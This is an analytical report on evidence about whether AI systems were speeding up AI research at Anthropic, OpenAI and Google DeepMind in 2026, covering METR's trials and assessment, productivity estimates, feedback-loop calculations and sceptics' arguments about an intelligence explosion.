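Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR asked said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The most enthusiastic users, who may most resemble the staff of an AI laboratory, were the most likely to be missing from the trial. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some participants ran several agents at once, which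 made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. METR thinks AI was likely speeding up developers by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3.

The gap arises because people take on tasks that AI makes much faster to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is of little use, the researcher has produced hardly any more value than in a week without AI. The same problem affects estimates from records of people's work. METR (2026) used transcripts from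 seven of its own staff to estimate that Claude Code made their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and considers these figures soft upper limits on the real gain.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more, and concluded that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unusual in other ways. Still, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, a rise that fits the change between the two trials.

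METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys for similar reasons. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

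The March poll improved on the earlier survey, which covered fewer than 20 people, by including many more respondents. It also excluded much of the low-value extra work by asking about projects they would have done anyway. But it still asked people to imagine their own jobs without AI. METR recommends asking managers instead, and asking about value rather than speed. Evidence from code output and the wider survey makes a twofold to threefold gain more plausible than a fourfold one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the fourfold figure that better models raised research effort by 9% per index point, short of the 15% needed. With a smaller gain, the increase would be even less than 9%.

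### Research done

Research speeds up by less than the people doing it, because experiments also need computing power. The rule of thumb that Kwa uses to allow for this, which raises uplift to the power 0.55, comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It gives the following chain for Anthropic:

| Step | If each line is as useful as before | If code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
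| Work per person | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

This agrees with the Mythos Preview system card, which, as Kwa quotes it, puts the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. Kwa points out that a doubling would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive, which would probably mean automating more than 90% of coding. Anthropic could therefore come close to fully automating coding before its measure of research speed doubled.

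OpenAI has published less about output and more about how much its researchers use AI. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 100-fold rise in internal coding's share of research compute over the six months to July, which means the share was 1% or less at the start of that period.

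These figures measure OpenAI's research inputs, not its output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. An agent's hour is also worth less than a researcher's if the agent spends it on a failed approach. Even if their hours were equally valuable, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as before, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research about 2.2 times as fast. The speedup would probably be smaller, because the rule is for faster researchers, and extra researchers working in parallel duplicate some effort.

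OpenAI does report one measure closer to research, the number of experiments per active experimenter. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be credited to AI. Agents also needed help with longer work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

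Choosing what to do next is one of those tasks. Anthropic compared Claude's suggested next step with the researcher's at moments where the researcher had gone off course, and Claude's was better 64% of the time. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision in a project resembled one of these two sets, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher had gone off course in over two-thirds of the decisions. An AI that made every decision would therefore probably do worse than a good researcher, though a researcher could still benefit from asking for its opinion when a project has stalled.

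Anthropic argues that research could keep speeding up even if Claude never develops good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People who spend all their time choosing directions can each steer much more of this work. The argument is reasonable, but the speedup has a limit. If choosing directions took a tenth of a researcher's time before AI, and everything else became instant, the researcher could complete at most ten times as many projects. Anthropic already reports that its employees have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

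### Better models

A research result can also fail to improve the models a company actually builds. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97%, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

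But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents worked many more hours than the two researchers could have worked in a week. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do research on a problem with a clear score, but much weaker evidence that the research leads to better models.

Some AI work reaches the finished product. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored training for a component that helps its models produce text faster. The resulting improvements raised text-generation efficiency by more than 15%. A gain like this lets the same chips run more AI systems doing research, but isolated successes don't show whether such gains are becoming more frequent.

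METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks more broadly for changes in the rate of public discoveries, whoever made them. The clearest change is in computer security. The makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Here too, the gain is smaller at later stages. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities reported across all software grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers may not have caught up yet, since exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

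In mathematics, METR found some acceleration in August but thought it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on a large preprint server didn't seem to contain more results than before, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. Both findings probably understate the change, because AI has since solved much more famous mathematical problems.

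METR found no clear acceleration by August in the third area, optimisation, which is the closest to the work of making AI more efficient. It examined seven records of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition and the chess program Stockfish, which kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year. AI systems had contributed to both training contests, but progress did not accelerate as it had in security.

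METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well AI does on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent much more money on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, and AI may also be better at that kind of search than at optimisation. But laboratories have good reason to keep improvements in training efficiency secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with building frontier models. The public record could therefore stay flat while progress inside the companies sped up. Evidence from the companies' own models conflicts. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, while Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up.

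## METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed comes from an unusually close look inside an AI company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

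METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). These dates matter because a model starts to help with research when staff get it, which can be long before customers do. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

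Outsiders can check even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR lists what it could and could not discuss, and says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

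### The measured acceleration

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
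| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, Brinsa notes, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One of those assumptions is how task difficulty is distributed. A small gain in ability can raise a score from 50% to 70% if a benchmark has many tasks of nearly the same difficulty, but the same rise takes a much larger gain if difficulty varies widely. Depending on this assumption, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore can't rule out that progress has barely accelerated.

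METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the comparison misleading. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could also make the later rate look faster.

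The acceleration could also have been a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year but also jumps once by 8. In the year of the jump it rises by 18 points, as if progress had sped up 1.8 times, and the next year it rises by 10 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results from the public models alone. Recent internal models make this less plausible because they kept to the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This is important evidence for a lasting change, but nobody outside Anthropic has tested those models.

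All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR said it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work had been slower. AI research includes a lot of messy work, so even an accurate doubling on the index might mean less than a doubling in the abilities that research needs.

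### A one-time shift into reinforcement learning

Models can also improve faster for a while when companies change how they allocate training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, explained an earlier acceleration this way. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months since, so annual growth rose from roughly threefold to tenfold. It suggested that companies had probably found a cheap source of progress in reinforcement learning and were increasing their spending on it much faster than their total spending.

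A shift like this can't go on for long. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold from a starting share of 5%. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. If the extra progress came from this shift, that extra progress will end then, whether or not AI has become better at research. The author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

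METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic could still have shifted more of its compute towards reinforcement learning, but METR also looked at training compute in each domain and at measures of reinforcement learning, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, so it already includes the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI identified as the driver of the earlier acceleration. The shift would have had to speed up again after that to explain a further doubling. This may have happened to some extent, since METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it is a less convincing explanation for an acceleration that lasted until October 2026.

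### Time horizons kept growing at a steady rate

METR's next measurements show no sign of the predicted slowdown. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had added much longer tasks to the test because the old ones had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

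The steady rate also doesn't show a new acceleration. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If that were still true and all models were now gaining points twice as fast, time horizons would be doubling in less than two months. They are not, possibly because the time-horizon trend covers public models, while METR's estimate for Anthropic depends partly on internal ones. A trend fitted over a long period can also hide a recent change, and the relation between the two measures may have shifted. Still, METR's time-horizon data give little support for a doubling in speed across the whole industry and fit the lower estimate of 1.4 better.

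*METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the speed of research inside companies only once models had time horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, or nearly 40 times the horizon of the best public models in November 2026. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI became useful to research much earlier than predicted, probably because researchers can supply the judgement that models lack and give them the rest of the work.

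The November tests also included work that needs more judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. This somewhat supports the concern that an index of well-specified tasks overstates progress in research as a whole.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, this means it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

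The interviews suggest that AI helps partly by making ideas faster to implement. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Running more experiments also takes more computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the researcher who estimated r in October argues that accounting for this compute lowers AI's share of the credit to less than half. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has a good reason to give them K times as much experiment compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, which lowers AI's share from METR's 80% to 44%.

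A test of whether acceleration is self-sustaining has to hold computing power fixed, so only the part of the speed-up due to labour counts. If the question is instead why Anthropic sped up, AI could reasonably get credit for the extra compute too, if the company bought it to test ideas that AI had made easy to generate. Even if training compute didn't grow faster, experiment compute might have, because experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute. Such figures going back to 2024 would show whether experiment compute grew unusually fast as progress accelerated.

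### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond to dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting that threshold in the policy's July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI's automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

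In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's estimates suggest this, since they put the speed-up at about two and AI's share at about 80%. But METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, progress could be twice as fast as the average without being twice as fast as Anthropic's best earlier stretch. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because Claude Code came out in February 2025 and AI may already have contributed to progress in the baseline period.

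Anthropic had given a lower figure in August. Its Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. There it estimated a speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From one of the leading indicators in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97.

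The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure, so "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR made this point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

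In a May review, METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's February report, saying its argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. By the autumn, that acceleration was the main thing to measure.

The share sale is a reason to treat Anthropic's statements with some caution, because a company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its models are improving quickly and will soon improve faster. But in August Anthropic published a lower figure than its private evidence supported, and in September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Neither fits well with the idea that the company was trying to exaggerate its progress. The sale is also a weaker objection to METR's estimate than the redactions are, because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. If the sale had any effect,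 it was most likely on which data Anthropic provided.

### How productive researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. AI research mainly improves algorithms, while overall progress also depends on training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 40-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective compute has to grow 1,600-fold (40 × 40) in a year. Training compute still grows only fourfold, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 400-fold, which would have taken 2.6 years at the old rate. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing only threefold a year, effective compute would have grown 12-fold, and doubling the pace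 would require 144-fold growth. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow 36-fold, which is 3.3 years of progress at the old rate. Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast is therefore about right, though slightly low for the second case.

Cotra widens this to a factor of two to three, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

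The answer depends heavily on how much overall progress has accelerated. The ranges below come from the same two assumptions about algorithms, tenfold and threefold a year:

| Speed of overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 2.7 to 3.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 3.0 times | 6.0 to 9.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 to 3.3 times | 6.8 to 10.6 times |
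| 3 times | 4.2 to 5.5 times | 18 to 31 times |

Including all developers' models gives an estimated speedup of 1.4 times, which would require only slightly more labour than the twofold to threefold uplift that code output and surveys suggested for the spring of 2026, whereas a doubling would require several times more. Much of the disagreement over how productive Anthropic's researchers have become therefore results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

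Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easier improvements faster. Before AI helped much, research effort roughly tripled each year, which kept algorithms improving at a steady rate. If algorithms now improve 2.6 times as fast, effort has to grow 2.6 times as fast too, or about 17-fold a year. People and chips still supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply a further factor of 5.8 each year. With equal weights, and no help from extra compute, that requires labour to rise a further 2.4-fold every three months. Starting from 6.8, the uplift would have to reach 16 after three months to keep up the new pace. Ten is therefore a fairly cautious figure if all the earlier steps are correct.

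The step from algorithms to labour is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. If Anthropic increased experiment compute beyond its old trend by the same factor as labour, as Tadepalli thinks it had reason to do, both would raise research speed, and the algorithmic speedup would not need to be squared to get the labour uplift. An uplift of 2.6 to 3.3 would then be enough to start the doubling. Hiring would further reduce the uplift needed from AI.

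A tenfold uplift is also a very demanding claim. Cotra compares it to a researcher who experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. This is worth much more than ten researchers, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition. A company with a fourfold uplift should be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April 2026, its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provided even a fourfold uplift.

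In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. However, people voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and the polls probably overstate the gain for the same reasons as earlier surveys.

A small trial provides better evidence, although it doesn't measure the total uplift. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could inflate the result by choosing tasks that suited AI.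 But speeding up code is one of the things AI does best, so the gain may be smaller in other parts of research.

### Whether a tenfold uplift passes the test

Even if Cotra's figure is right, the loop may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' test requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each index point, assuming a return to research of 1. If labour and chips have equal weights and the number of chips is fixed, ten times as much labour raises research effort about 3.2-fold. At 15% per point, that increase takes about 7.5 points, so the loop passes the test only if Anthropic gained the whole uplift within about 7.5 points.

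The 3.2-fold gain probably took longer. It works out to 5.5% per point if spread over the 21 index points between Claude Opus 4.5 and the best public model, which gives a loop strength of 0.36. With a return to research of 2, the strength would be 0.71, still below the threshold of one.

However, the gain may have come late. Kwa put the uplift at about 2.5 in the spring. If it reached ten by October, labour quadrupled in about five months and research effort doubled. Models gain about seven points in five months at the rate implied by METR's time horizons, if five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. Effort has to double within 4.5 points to pass the test. Over seven points, it would have risen by about 10% per point, giving the loop a strength of 0.65, or 1.3 with a return of 2. If Anthropic's own models improved faster than public ones, they gained more points in that time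 and the loop was weaker than this estimate.

The trial with Fable 5 supports the same conclusion. An uplift of 1.8 between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is a 1.34-fold gain in research effort, which passes only if the models are less than two index points apart. They came out months apart, so the real gap is almost certainly larger. With a return of 2, the gain would still pass if the gap were almost four points.

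These calculations treat Cotra's tenfold figure as a measurement, although Cotra inferred it from the acceleration itself. If other causes contributed to the acceleration, the uplift was smaller and the loop was weaker. The other large unknown is the return to research. If the return is 1, a tenfold uplift doesn't pass under any of these timing assumptions. If it is 2, the uplift passes only if much of the gain came in the summer and autumn of 2026.

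### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because better models speed up researchers further, which brings even better models sooner. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but quotes a slower forecast from the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

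A one-year extrapolation requires assumptions about whether progress will keep accelerating and, if so, how much progress each doubling of speed takes. As a toy example, suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and its speed doubles again each time AI advances as much as it used to in a year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a year. If instead each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes six months. If the past year's acceleration was a one-time gain, progress stays twice as fast.

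| What happens to the speed of progress | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same amount of progress | 1 year | 2 years | No limit | No limit |
| Each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| It stays twice as fast as before | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years | 4 years |

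The entries give total progress from now, in years at the old rate. The first case can't continue for long, because software would approach its limits, but it could produce extremely capable systems before then.

The first case can hold for even a year only if the uplift keeps rising fast enough to make up for harder problems, and on most of the estimates above, it does not. Experiments must also not become the bottleneck as labour grows, and the gains have to extend from well-specified tasks to deciding what to research. It also matters whether AI caused most of the acceleration, since gains from hiring or shifting compute would not compound in the same way.

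METR provides some support for the assumption about experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments is among the strongest reasons to expect the loop to stall. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects AI to use fewer experiments or expects Anthropic to buy enough chips. Only the first would help sustain the acceleration with a fixed number of chips.

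The evidence on research judgement gives less support to a one-year forecast. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Chan and Huamani quote Anthropic's researchers as describing "signs of life", which suggested that this could change soon. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. Greenblatt, for example, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

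Outsiders might get little warning if the extrapolation proved correct. In the toy calculation, the explosive case and the case with a doubling every six months are identical for the first nine months. An observer who waited for the totals to differ would have less than three months left, and possibly none if the company kept its best models internal for that long.

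## Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up, and the sceptics' explanations

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. "End-to-end" means the whole process of making a better model, rather than single steps such as writing code. The company also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. A few weeks later, by contrast, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

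### What Google measured

Google based the finding on an internal index of its models' capabilities. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

The index rates finished models, so it tracks the ability curve and doesn't directly measure feedback. A steady rise can still be fast. On Epoch AI's index, a five-point gain once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on that scale means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

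Google's explanation for Argon is plausible, since a bigger training run raises a model's score even if research is no faster. On Epoch AI's index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If Google's index behaves similarly, a model 4.5 points above the trend needs only one more doubling of compute than usual. Outsiders would need to know the size of Argon's training run to check this.

People were still doing much of the work on code at Google DeepMind, according to Google's figures. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that by September AI was making 91.3% of code changes there. But only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

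The 88.1% figure is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it looks. Suppose 100 changes used to take engineers an hour each. If the autonomous changes now take no human time and the rest still take an hour each, engineers work 1.14 times as fast. If the rest take 20 minutes each, engineers work 3.4 times as fast, even though people are still involved in 88.1% of the changes. The cut-off also puts a change that needed three short messages in the same category as one an engineer mostly rewrote. Google would have to publish the time people spend on each change to show how much AI helps.

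### Whether the later interview contradicts the report

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more enthusiastic account in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI was helping researchers design network architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

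Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose Google's researchers, working without AI, would have raised the index by 10 points one year and only 6 the next, because the easier improvements were gone. If AI supplies the missing 4 points, it accounts for 40% of the second year's progress, yet the index rises by 10 points in both years. The feedback in this case is just strong enough to keep the pace steady.

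The two statements are harder to reconcile on Argon itself. In October Google attributed the model's high score to compute and investment, and in November Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a run of releases that included Argon. Both could have contributed, especially if AI helped engineers manage a larger training run. But Google could not have changed how it builds models much in the six weeks between the statements, so they probably differ mostly in emphasis.

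Kavukcuoglu also credited AI for the faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release several variants from one round of research, so these launches are little evidence of how long a model takes to help produce a better successor. The feedback loop depends on this time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero.

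### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Informed people draw opposite conclusions from AI's growing role in research. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who consider AI's role a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but doubts that even fully autonomous research would cause a runaway explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI use brings sharply diminishing returns, however impressive the figures for it look, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary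 just to avoid a slowdown. Google's steady index, published a few weeks later, fits this view well.

If the threshold is a loop strength of one, Naam's estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This is far below the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, but replacing their fourfold uplift with Kwa's estimate that research was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast gives a result close to Naam's. Spread over the same 16 index points, Kwa's estimate is a gain of 2.5% to 3.7% per point. With a return to research of 1, the loop's strength is then 0.16 to 0.24, and it would have to be about four to six times as strong to reach the threshold.

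The estimate is therefore reasonable for early 2026, but it is as uncertain as the higher ones for the same reasons. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, is agnostic because the case rests on "a lot of assumptions".

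Naam's other main evidence is the length of the tasks AI can do inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with two sets of predictions. The first set is models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted into METR time horizons. The second comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The table shows how many times longer the predicted tasks are than those AI completes 80% of the time in real work.

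| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI's figure | Compared with Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon converted from index scores | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The gaps are large, which is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as the length of project a company can hand over to AI. But these charts plot task length against time, so they don't measure how much an improvement in AI helps build the next model. A company whose AI could complete only short tasks could still have a strong feedback loop if each small gain in ability made its researchers much more productive.

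A constant gap could be a delay. If real work followed the same trend as METR's tests, with a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that it trailed the tests by about 18 months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either prediction implied. If this continues, each benchmark gain will add less useful research ability, which would weaken the self-improvement loop.

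However, four months is a short period, and employees choose which tasks to give to AI. Once agents can handle routine work, people may start giving them vaguer and harder tasks, so success rates for tasks of a given length could stay flat even though the agents have improved. A company could check this by giving every new model the same set of old internal tasks.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

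Nathan Lambert agrees that models have become central to AI development, but expects friction to absorb much of the gain. *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, sets out three conditions for an explosion: models must be able to keep producing better models, each must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

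Part of the argument is an older idea, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. The evidence in the passage Lambert quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research, where the number of researchers can grow as the software improves. The return to research already measures how fast improvements get harder to find, and estimates of it fall both above and below one.

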